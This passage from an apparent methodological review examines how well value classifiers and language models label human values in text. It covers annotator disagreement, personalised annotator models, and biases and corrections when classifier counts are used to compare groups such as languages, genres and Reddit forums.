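Suppose, with invented numbers, that A(US, US) is 0.85, A(India, US) is 0.80 and A(US, India) is 0.82. Changing the text then lowers A by 0.05, and changing the readers lowers it by 0.03. If the two effects added up, A(India, India) would be 0.77. A result of 0.70 would mean that the classifier has a further problem with the way Indian readers understand Indian texts, perhaps because they recognise local references that American readers miss. Kiesel and colleagues measured only the equivalents of A(US, US) and A(India, US), using F1 and without matching the topics, so their results can't be used to estimate the other two values.

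Two groups of Americans would also disagree somewhat, so the researchers should score the classifier against a second American group and count only the additional drop in score with Indian readers as a difference between countries. Giving everyone the same topics also removes subjects such as caste that may be the hardest for an American classifier. A separate set of local topics would show how much these subjects matter.

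To test the effect of language as well, one group of Polish readers could label Polish posts in the original while a similar group labels English translations of them. If the two groups' labels differ more than those of two groups reading the same version, the extra difference would come from the translation, since the writers, topics and readers' backgrounds match.

The English-language version of this design would not be much larger than the project Kiesel and colleagues completed. Their annotators took an average of two minutes and 40 seconds per argument, or about 90 eight-hour days in total. At that rate, the crossed design would take about 133 eight-hour days with 2,000 arguments from each country and three readers from each country per argument. A category that applies to 5% of arguments would then have 100 cases per country, enough to detect a difference in recall of about 0.14.

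## How far readers agree on which values a text expresses

In this section, "context" means the reader. People from the same country see different values in the same text, and people from different countries may too. F1 and AUC measure how well a classifier reproduces reference labels, so disagreement among the people who supplied those labels affects every score.

Suppose that 60% of readers think a post expresses humility. A classifier that answers yes agrees with 60% of them, which is the best any answer can do. If a researcher asks three readers and takes the majority view, the label will be yes with a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65. Two such panels would give the same label only 54% of the time. Even a classifier that predicted exactly how readers were split would match the reference label only about 65% of the time on posts like this.

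### Agreement among trained annotators

Raw agreement can look high for a rare value because most texts get a no from everyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement expected if the annotators gave out their labels at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If two annotators each mark purity in 10 of 100 tweets, and only five tweets are marked by both, each annotator confirms half of the other's purity labels. They give the same answer for 90 tweets, but chance alone would produce 82 matches, so kappa is 0.44. A variant called PABAK assumes that chance would produce only 50 matches. It equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the share of tweets given the same answer, so it is 0.80 for the same labels.

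Skorski and Landowska report a PABAK for care of 0.71 on the Twitter corpus, 0.67 on Reddit and 0.33 on the news corpus, so pairs of annotators gave the same answer for roughly 86%, 84% and 67% of texts. Fu and Rizoiu warn that high agreement on rare categories may come partly from the many texts where annotators agree the category is absent.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the texts. For the experts who labelled ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues report an alpha of 0.486 over the 19 values, and 0.546 when they merge these into the original ten. Alpha for the 19 values varies by language, from 0.340 in German to 0.680 in Greek. Only Greek passes 0.667, a threshold that researchers often cite.

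These figures probably overstate agreement on the whole task, because they cover only passages that two annotators marked with at least half the words in common. They leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw none. In one disagreement that was counted, about a sentence on hiring qualified drivers to get children to school safely, one annotator chose universal concern and the other chose societal security.

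Experts agree with each other only slightly more than non-experts do. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was about 0.10 higher. Their own curators later settled the disagreements, so the final labels are more consistent than the initial ones, but a new reader won't necessarily agree with a curator's decision.

Agreement also depends on the list of values and the instructions. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes an experiment in which colleagues assigned up to three of 67 values to passages about AI from parliamentary speeches. Agreement was poor on nearly every measure. Some values, such as compassion and empathy, were close in meaning, and one annotator declined to choose a value for seven of 20 texts. The annotators were also unsure whose values to label. In one speech, a British MP says that others see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby,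 while she hates driving. An annotator could label the MP's interest in convenience, the independence her opponents want to protect, or both.

Readers agree more when the list of values is shorter and they must choose only one. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 people read 1,000 Russian texts, with two people per text, and chose each text's main value from Schwartz's original ten values. The pairs chose the same value for 62.4% of texts (a kappa of 0.582). Two language models had already agreed on a main value for each text, and at least one of the two people chose that value for 95% of the texts. Many of the disagreements therefore seem to be about which of several plausible values is the main one.

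### How 1,079 Americans read the same posts

Epstein and colleagues studied which Schwartz values ordinary readers see in social media posts. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans in May 2024, removed those that were hard to understand or sexually explicit, and used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express the rarer values. After completing a training exercise and passing a short test on the meaning of the values, 1,079 US adults each rated 30 posts for all 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. This gave 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

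Readers' comments show that they found different values in the same posts. One post warned of a strong solar storm. One reader praised it for giving others useful information, which suggests care for people. Another wrote about the beauty of the northern lights and connected the post with humility and nature. When a newly drafted football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one reader saw caring and dependability and another saw achievement.

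To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how strongly each person saw them in a post, then correlated the rankings. The table shows how well one person's ratings match five alternatives, averaged over posts.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
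| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed relatively well. The personalised model combines the fine-tuned model's predictions with a person's answers to 25 calibration questions, each about how far a particular post reflects a given value.

To choose these questions, Epstein and colleagues had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts for all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. They subtracted each combination's average from its individual ratings to leave only the differences between people, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these differences. For example, some people might see caring in several posts where others see achievement. They turned the most extreme combination in each of the 25 strongest patterns into a question.

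The 25 patterns account for 86% of the variation, but the strongest 25 would account for at least half even in random data, because with 51 people there can be at most 50 patterns.

Readers were also more likely to see a value in a post if they held that value more strongly themselves. This was true for eight of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation, personal security, and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Part of the pattern could also come from people who give high ratings on any questionnaire.

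Scharfbillig and colleagues reported only weak and unsystematic links between the values of the experts who labelled ValuesML and the labels they chose. Detailed labelling rules may have left these experts less room to project their own values onto the texts, though the two studies also used different texts and methods.

### Do people agree with the model more than with each other?

Epstein and colleagues conclude that people agree with their fine-tuned model more than with other people, since agreement with the model was 0.294, 46% higher than the 0.201 between people. The comparison is correct, but it favours the model because predictions of the average judgment are less idiosyncratic than one person's judgments. The same applies to the test of GPT-4 on Reddit comments.

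A simple calculation shows how much averaging can help. Assume that every rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, and that two people's ratings have a correlation of r. The correlation between one person and the average of k others is then

r / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

With r = 0.201, the formula gives 0.33 for the average of five others and approaches 0.45 for a very large group. A model could therefore agree with people far more than they agree with each other just by predicting the average well. The observed figure for the group average, 0.260, is lower than the formula suggests, partly because ratings on a seven-point scale don't fit its assumptions exactly.

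The group average is the fairer comparison, and against it the fine-tuned model's lead falls from 46% to 13%. Even that lead may be slightly overstated, because Epstein and colleagues rounded the group average to whole numbers, which discards information. Still, they estimate that the model agrees with a person about as well as the average of eight or more other people does, which makes it useful to a researcher who can't afford eight raters per post.

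Rank correlation is also unstable here because most ratings are 0. If one reader rates caring 1, another rates achievement 1, and both rate everything else 0, they agree on 17 of the 19 values but have a correlation of −0.06. If both rate every value 0, the correlation is undefined, so the analysis leaves out a case of perfect agreement. For these reasons, Epstein and colleagues call the measure a lower bound on agreement. But it can also overstate agreement, because if one reader rates caring 1, another rates it 6, and both rate everything else 0, their correlation is 1.

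They therefore report a second measure, the average distance from the group's rating. The fine-tuned model is still closer than a single person, with an average distance of 0.76 points on the seven-point scale compared with 1.11. For individual people, the distance is largest for caring and humility (1.62 each) and smallest for personal security (0.41). But few readers saw personal security in any post, so the small distance mostly reflects agreement that it was absent.

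The personalised model's further gain, from 0.294 to 0.334, suggests that some disagreement follows stable differences between readers. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the 25 answers. Epstein and colleagues kept the test posts out of training but not the test readers, so the model had trained on an average of about 17 of each person's 30 posts. The 25 answers together are also nearly unique to each person, so the model could use them to identify someone whose ratings were in the training data. A test on people absent from training would show whether the questions are enough for a new user. Training the same model without the answers would also help separate their effect from that of extra data, since the personalised model learned from 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned GPT-4o from only 600.

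### A model of each annotator

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, modelled the 23 annotators of the Twitter corpus directly. For each foundation, their classifier predicts whether a given annotator would label a tweet with the virtue, the vice or neither. BERT turns the tweet into one score per option, l, and the simpler version of the model adds a personal adjustment for annotator j:

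l′ = l + Bⱼ.

Bⱼ contains three numbers, so the adjustments for all 23 annotators require only 69 numbers. If an annotator rarely reports harm, for example, the model lowers its harm score for that annotator by the same amount on every tweet. The fuller version gives each annotator a separate final network layer, so it can account for annotators responding to different features of a tweet.

The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for predicting individual annotators' labels on tweets absent from training.

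| Foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Personal adjustment | Personal layer | Gain from the personal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The personal adjustment helps most with authority and purity, which are among the foundations on which the annotators agreed least. The gain may reflect little more than how readily each person uses a label, because the model did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with counts of how often each annotator chose each option.

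The personal layer must capture something more, but not necessarily a moral perspective. Some groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets, so an annotator's identity may also give the model information about a tweet's topic and how common each value is in tweets on that topic. Having all annotators label the same tweets would remove this ambiguity.

The personal layer lowers performance on combined labels. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single answer, macro-F1 was well below that of an ordinary classifier trained on combined labels. Many of these predictions were for annotators who had never labelled tweets of that kind, so the model had to predict their responses without any such labels to learn from. The version with the simple adjustment did about as well as the ordinary classifier.

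### Predicting which texts divide readers

A researcher may only need to know that a text is contentious, without predicting who will say what. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, looked for features of a text that go with disagreement. If a share p of annotators choose a label, they measure disagreement by the entropy,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

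and average it over all the labels. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 when the annotators split evenly, and 0.92 when one of three dissents.

Features such as length, emotional tone and irony explain about 18% of the variation in disagreement between annotators on the Twitter corpus, 10% on Reddit and 3% on the Touché23 arguments. Annotators disagree more about texts with more sentences. Irony increases disagreement about moral foundations, while personal stories reduce it. Falk and Lapesa expect the annotators' backgrounds to explain much of the rest, but the corpora don't record them.

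Small panels also limit how much of the disagreement any feature can explain. If 30% of all readers would choose a label, three annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time and split the other 63%. Equally contentious texts can therefore have an entropy of 0 or 0.92, depending on who happened to label them.

Falk and Lapesa then trained two versions of RoBERTa, one on majority labels and the other on the share of annotators who chose each label, so that two votes out of three became a target of 0.67. They measured whether the model's predictions were uncertain for the same texts that annotators disagreed on.

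| Corpus | Correlation with human disagreement, trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.505 | 0.535 |
| Reddit | 0.291 | 0.407 |
| Touché23 arguments | 0.155 | 0.253 |

Training a classifier on vote shares thus makes its probabilities a better, though still rough, guide to disagreement. Macro-F1 against the majority labels fell only slightly, by less than 0.02 on each corpus. The change doesn't reliably improve predictions for the annotators whose labels the classifier predicts worst. For the bottom fifth of annotators, average F1 rose by 0.007 on Twitter and on the arguments but fell by 0.045 on Reddit.

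The same experiment shows roughly how much disagreement contributes to low scores. On Reddit, the majority label has an average F1 of 0.745 against individual annotators, and RoBERTa trained on majority labels reaches 0.727, so there is little room for a single set of labels to do better. On the arguments, the majority label reaches 0.795 and RoBERTa only 0.619. Disagreement can't explain that gap, so the classifier must be missing values on which the annotators largely agree. The Twitter figures are harder to interpret, because RoBERTa matches individual annotators better (0.733) than their own majority label does (0.650).

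In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement directly, using eight values and the four Touché23 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. One example argued that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics. One annotator labelled it universalism, and another labelled it achievement and personal security.

One way to predict whether annotators will disagree about a text is to have a model predict each annotator's labels and check whether they differ. Another is to train a model on examples to predict disagreement directly. In a comparison, the first approach had an average F1 of at most 0.36, while the second reached 0.70 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama 3.1.

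Predicting each annotator's label separately can overstate how much annotators agree. Suppose each of the four annotators independently has a 0.4 probability of seeing achievement in an argument. The best guess for each is no, so the model predicts that all four will agree. But the probability that they do is only 0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴, or about 0.16.

However, the gap between 0.36 and 0.80 probably exaggerates the difference between the two approaches. For the direct approach, Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrased arguments until divided and undivided cases were about equally common. They could not do this for the approach that predicts each person's labels. Random guessing has an F1 of 0.51 in their results, higher than any model using that second approach, so the two approaches were probably tested on different proportions of divided cases. The direct approach would have lower precision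 on ordinary arguments, where divided cases may be less common. Four annotators are also too few to show which arguments would divide the public.

### One correct label or several

Researchers who treat disagreement as error assume that each text has a best label and that annotators sometimes miss it. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) takes this approach and reports that removing the noisiest annotations from the training data improves classifiers. Annotators do get tired, misread tweets and forget definitions, and averaging or checking their work reduces such mistakes. But if classifiers are tested against labels that combine annotators' votes, removing dissenting votes from the training data should raise their scores even when those votes reflect legitimate readings.

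The opposing view, which researchers call perspectivism, treats disagreement as information about the readers. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of moralising passages from several genres, describes departures from its reference labels as variance rather than error. The results of Epstein and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues partly support this view, because a model could not predict purely random mistakes. But mistakes can also be predictable. An annotator who has misunderstood "purity" will misapply it in the same way every time, and a personalised model will learn that mistake.

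Some labels are also mistakes that few readers would defend as a matter of perspective. For example, *The Moralization Corpus* reports that many language models label a passage as moralising whenever it contains a word like "duty" or "responsibility", even in a neutral description or a quotation.

Asking the same people to label some texts again a few months later would help separate these explanations. If a reader sees humility in a post the first time but not the second, the difference is probably noise. If the reader gives the same answer twice, the label reflects either a stable perspective or a stable misunderstanding, and asking for reasons can often show which. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of disagreement mixes perspective with noise, and neither Epstein and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues had people relabel the same texts to separate the two.

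The better approach depends on the purpose. A political scientist who wants to know whether green parties appeal to universalism more than conservative parties do needs to define universalism the same way for every manifesto. Expert labels with a curator suit this work, because differences between annotators could otherwise look like differences between parties. The results then describe which values the manifestos express under the theory's definitions, not which values voters see in them.

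A personalised model makes more sense for a social media service that lets people choose to see more posts about caring, because a user who sees achievement in the football player's post gains little from knowing that most people see caring. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest flagging arguments that people are likely to read differently, so that someone moderating a public consultation can ask follow-up questions. The moderator may not need either a majority label or a personalised one.

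A health agency testing a vaccination message needs to know how each group of readers understands it, because an average could hide that half the readers see care and the other half see a threat to their freedom. The agency should therefore report the share of each group that sees a given value in the message, with enough readers per group to make the shares reliable.

Keeping every annotator's labels makes all these uses possible, because a researcher can combine individual labels later but cannot recover them from a majority vote. Others can also check how much a result depends on the rule for combining labels. Changing that rule was enough to reverse the conclusion about whether Claude overlooks loyalty.

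## Using classifiers to count values and compare groups

Researchers usually apply a value classifier to thousands of texts and add up the labels to estimate how common a value is, or whether one group expresses it more than another. The texts usually differ from the classifier's training data, so "context" here again means the domain. Errors on single texts may cancel out in the total or may all push it in the same direction, and F1 doesn't show which.

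### Value profiles on Reddit

In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2023) studied whether people disagree online because they hold different values. They estimated value profiles for about 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. A BERT classifier identified which of the ten original Schwartz values appeared in a user's comments, and the user's profile gives each value's share of the total. The classifier was trained on the arguments collected by Kiesel and colleagues and on ValueNet, a set of short scenarios about moral decisions.

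The classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 on unseen texts from these two collections. It scored 0.57 on the arguments when trained only on ValueNet, and 0.46 on ValueNet when trained only on the arguments. Reddit was also new to the classifier, so its score there may be closer to the two lower figures. Van der Meer and colleagues had no labelled Reddit comments to test this, and they acknowledge that the classifier may make unknown errors.

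Van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests with different topics and settings. Only six gave noticeable evidence that people who disagree have less similar value profiles, and most favoured no difference. Errors in the profiles could be hiding a real link. When the researchers replaced one profile in each pair with questionnaire answers from 26 people, most results became inconclusive.

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained a similar classifier on the same two collections and applied it to nine million posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit forums. They did test it on Reddit text, by having three annotators rank sets of three posts by how closely they related to a given value. Each set had one post to which the classifier gave a high probability for that value, one medium and one low. The classifier's order had an average rank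 correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' combined order, compared with 0.63 between annotators.

This shows that the classifier tends to rank more relevant posts higher, but not that it counts them correctly. Halving every probability would leave the rankings unchanged but would also halve each forum's score, which is an average of these probabilities. Borenstein and colleagues decided against labelling random posts because few of them express any value, but posts without a value are needed to measure the classifier's false positive rate.

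Borenstein and colleagues also compared the forum scores with surveys. Across the forums of US states, the score for tradition had a correlation of 0.55 with conservative ideology and 0.63 with religiosity. Across 32 countries, the scores for the ten values had an average correlation of −0.03 with questionnaire results. They suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and that people behave differently online. Classifier errors could also explain the near-zero correlation, and we can't tell these explanations apart without labelled posts from each country.

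### Social media feeds and chatbot conversations

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose which values they want to see more or less of on X. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. A program multiplies the ratings by the person's chosen weights, adds them up and sorts the posts by the total.

They checked GPT-4o's ratings on about 4,500 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues collected. The model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single person differed from the average of the others by 1.07. In a separate experiment, people saw their normal feed next to one sorted by a single value, and identified the sorted feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

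These results support using the ratings to sort posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also use them to measure ordinary feeds, where they report that values with a personal focus are much stronger than values with a social focus. Their figures convert to average ratings of about 0.6 and 0.2 points per post, so the gap is smaller than GPT-4o's typical error. The gap could still be real, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but the average size of the errors doesn't show whether they went in opposite directions. The two strongest values in the feeds, hedonism and stimulation, are among the three on which GPT-4o was less accurate than a single person.

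Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, counted values in 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the values in its own words rather than choosing from a fixed list, which produced 3,307 different values for the chatbot alone. The researchers then compared tasks and found, for example, that "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice.

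For privacy reasons, nobody could read these conversations, so six reviewers checked the method on 80 others that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the values listed for the chatbot in 98.8% of cases and those listed for the user in 93.8%. Accepting a reasonable list is easier than producing the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with each other, and 80 conversations are too few to show whether the labels are equally accurate for every task.

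A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), compares three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each of 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. Claude's answers scored closer to warmth in Hindi and Arabic and closer to rigour in English and Russian. With about 15,000 conversations per language, chance would shift a language's average by only about 0.01 standard deviations, so a small bias in the labelling could produce a difference that looks statistically certain.

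According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translations are a useful check because the labels should stay the same when only the language changes. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

### How the threshold changes the count

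Most of these checks concern single texts, but Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested value counts against the expert labels in the ValuesML corpus. Their classifier averages the probabilities of three DeBERTa models and has a macro-F1 of 0.335 with a tuned threshold. They chose all thresholds and corrections on validation documents and tested them on the corpus's separate test set.

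At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the annotators (a mention is one value in one sentence). With the single threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on the validation sentences, it found 28% more than they did.

The threshold that maximises F1 is the right choice for a competition scored by F1, but it gives too high a count because F1 does not take into account sentences correctly left unlabelled. For a rare value, a low threshold therefore gives a better F1. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 it can reach. For an F1 of 0.335, that is about 0.17, so the classifier should report a value even when the value is almost five times as likely to be absent as present.

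Yeste and Rosso recommend matching prevalence instead. If annotators found a value in 13 of every 1,000 validation sentences, the researcher sets the threshold so that the classifier also flags 13 of every 1,000. Missed cases and false alarms are then equally common and cancel out in the total. On the test sentences, this brought the total number of mentions to within 1% of the annotators' figure, and macro-F1 was almost unchanged at 0.336. Thresholds based on only 50 labelled documents typically gave a total within 4.4%.

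However, the test was easy in one respect, because the validation and test documents come from the same pool. Assuming that each value was as common in the test set as in the validation set was almost as accurate as using the classifier, with an average error per value of 0.27 percentage points compared with 0.21. For single languages, whose mix of values differs from that of the whole corpus, the classifier's totals were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

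### Why differences between groups shrink

Yeste and Rosso explain the problem with an example. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. In both genres, a classifier finds half of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences. It therefore flags 11.3% of manifesto sentences (7% correctly and 4.3% wrongly) and 7.7% of news sentences (3% correctly and 4.7% wrongly). The average of the two rates is nearly right, but the measured gap between manifestos and news is 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.

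In general, with hit rate r, false-alarm rate f and true prevalence π, the expected count is

rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π.

When two groups have the same r and f, subtracting one count from the other removes the first f, so

counted difference = (r − f) × true difference.

Here r − f is 0.45, and 0.45 × 8 is 3.6. Forman published this result in 2008. More data doesn't help, because the formula describes the average result, not chance error.

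The formula also shows why a threshold that gives the right total can fail for individual languages. With the rates in the example, the count is correct only when the value appears in about 9.1% of sentences. The classifier overcounts in any group where the value is rarer and undercounts where it is more common.

Yeste and Rosso compared every pair of the nine original languages on all 19 values, 684 differences in all. With matched thresholds, differences in the classifier counts were on average 0.58 times as large as those in the expert labels, so a difference of 10 points would appear as about 6. Of the 126 differences that were statistically significant in the expert labels, the classifier counts detected 49%.

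Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels did not solve this. Yeste and Rosso first calibrated the probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of the sentences given a probability of 0.3 express the value. The calibrated averages gave an accurate total for the corpus but shrank the differences between languages to 37% of their actual size. Uncalibrated averages, like those Borenstein and colleagues calculated for Reddit forums, overstated the total by 14% and halved the differences between languages.

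### Why the standard correction overshoots

If r and f are known, a researcher can solve the formula for the true prevalence:

π = (count − f) / (r − f).

In the example, (0.113 − 0.05)/0.45 recovers the 14% in manifestos, and the same calculation recovers the 6% in news. Researchers call the result an adjusted count. On the real data, this correction and two refinements of it gave estimated differences between manifestos and news that were 2.6 to 3.9 times too large.

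They failed because the classifier makes errors at different rates in the two genres. For universal concern, it wrongly flags 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lack the value but only 2.8% of such news sentences. It finds 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. Judging by the value's overall frequency, its true prevalence is about 14% in manifestos and 4% in news. At these error rates, the classifier would flag about 14.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.3% of news sentences. The uncorrected gap is almost exactly right because the extra false alarms in manifestos happen to make up for the missed cases.

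The gap was already correct, but the correction then divides it by r − f for both genres together, roughly 0.42, which turns 10 points into about 25. Yeste and Rosso took their error rates from the validation documents and got a gap of 30.4 points, compared with 10.2 in the expert labels.

With matched thresholds and no correction, the counted differences between manifestos and news were almost exactly the right size on average. But this accuracy depends on two errors cancelling out, which may not happen in another corpus. Measuring the error rates separately in each genre removed the bias on average, but made the estimates too imprecise to detect any of the nine significant genre differences.

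A significance test doesn't protect against such errors either. Calibrated averages gave 13 significant differences between manifestos and news, but five of these were not significant in the expert labels. The test estimates how much the result would change with other documents, so it can't detect mistakes that the classifier would repeat on those documents.

### Correcting each group with its own labelled documents

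The remedy that worked best measures the classifier's error directly in each group. It starts with the average calibrated probability in the group's new documents and adds the average error on documents from the same group that people have labelled:

estimate = average on new documents + (annotators' share − classifier's average on labelled documents).

Suppose the classifier's average for a value is 7.7% in new Greek documents and 7.5% in the labelled Greek documents, where annotators found the value in 5.9% of the sentences. The corrected estimate for the new documents is 7.7 + (5.9 − 7.5), or 6.1%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require the classifier to make errors at the same rate in every group.

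The table compares this method with the others. A size of 1 means that differences are right on average. The last column gives the share of the 126 significant language differences that each method detected.

| Method | Mentions found, relative to annotators | Size of genre differences | Size of language differences | Language differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, threshold 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 42% |
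| Count, best macro-F1 threshold | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Count, matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Calibrated averages | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Adjusted counts, matched thresholds | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 37% |
| Labelled documents only, no classifier | 1.00 | not reported | not reported | 74% |
| Calibrated averages, corrected per group | 1.00 | not reported | not reported | 86% |

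The classifier is still useful when every group has labelled documents. Using those documents alone to estimate differences between languages gave an average error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.94 for the corrected averages. If the labelled documents in one language happen to express a value more often than usual, the classifier's average on them will tend to be high too, so subtracting it removes some of this chance variation.

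The method needed about 58 labelled documents per language, or some 1,650 sentences, to detect 86% of the significant differences. With about 22 documents per language, it detected 60%, compared with 51% for counts. With about six, it did worse than counts.

A researcher with fewer labelled documents can use the validation data to measure what fraction of the true differences the classifier recovers, then divide new differences by that fraction. This correction brought language differences from 0.58 to 0.90 of their true size. It lowered the average error of the significant differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points, but raised the average error of all 684 differences from 1.29 to 1.54, because dividing by a number below 1 also enlarges the noise in small differences. The fraction has to come from the same kind of comparison. When Yeste and Rosso applied the fraction for languages to manifestos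 and news, those differences became about 1.5 times too large.

### One labelling team per language

A different team annotated each language in ValuesML, and the share of sentences marked as containing values ranged from 30% in French and English to 86% in Hebrew. The "true" differences between languages in this audit therefore reflect both the texts and the teams. The per-group correction is fitted to both, so part of its success may come from reproducing each team's habits.

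This also makes the shrinkage harder to judge. The classifier was trained on labels from all nine teams, and its input is mostly translated sentences with no indication of who labelled them, so it applies roughly an average standard. If the Hebrew team assigned labels more readily than the French team, the classifier's smaller differences would describe the texts more accurately, even though they count as errors in the audit.

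Yeste and Rosso repeated the comparison using each value's share of all value mentions and reached the same conclusions. Using shares removes differences in how often teams applied any label, but not a team's preference for a particular value. Separating differences between the texts from differences between the teams would require one group of annotators to label documents from several languages.

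The comparison of manifestos with news is more reliable, because each team labelled both. The 19 differences fell in almost the same order when the genres were compared only within the same language (a rank correlation of 0.98).

### A prompted model that reversed a difference

Yeste and Rosso also counted the labels of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters. When prompted with solved examples, it overcounted value mentions by 86%. First filtering out sentences without values reduced the excess to 61%. After the model was fine-tuned on the training labels, it undercounted value mentions by 54%.

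For stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, the prompted model reversed the difference between genres. The experts found it in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, while Gemma with the filter found it in 1.7% and 4.9%. If the model's error rates were the same in both genres, a reversal could occur only if it flagged sentences without the value more often than sentences with it. More likely, its error rates differ between genres. For example, it may label surprising events in the news as stimulation and miss calls for change in manifestos.

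The reversal also appeared on the validation sentences and without the filter, so it is not specific to one test set. But it comes from a single run with one set of examples, and Gemma was the best of only four models small enough to run on an inexpensive graphics card. Gemma dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. The result shows that a prompted model can get the direction of a difference wrong, but it does not show that a current model would.

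*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence, though it is not specifically about values. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right on economics than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for half. The most common error was missing a real effect, as expected if labelling errors shrink the measured differences.

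Baumann and colleagues are less positive about corrections based on human labels. The methods they tested reduced false discoveries but could raise the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, whereas the per-group correction found more of the real language differences in ValuesML. The number of labels may partly explain this contrast, since Baumann and colleagues report results for as few as 100 human labels. Yeste and Rosso also trained their classifier on the corpus it measured, which most researchers can't do with a new source.

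### Comparing thousands of groups

Labelling 20 documents per group is realistic when comparing nine languages or a few parties, but not when comparing thousands of Reddit forums. Borenstein and colleagues studied 11,616 forums, which would require about 232,000 labelled posts. Even that might not be enough, because a Reddit comment often has only a few sentences, while a ValuesML document has about 28.

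A cheaper option is to label random posts from a few dozen forums and compare the classifier's counts with those labels. This would show roughly how much the classifier shrinks or enlarges differences between forums, and whether it reverses any of them. To find enough examples of rare values, researchers could oversample posts to which the classifier gives high probabilities, as long as they weight each post to correct for this. Such a sample would support claims about forums in general, but a claim about one forum, such as the vegan forum's strong opposition to conformity, would still need labelled posts from that forum.
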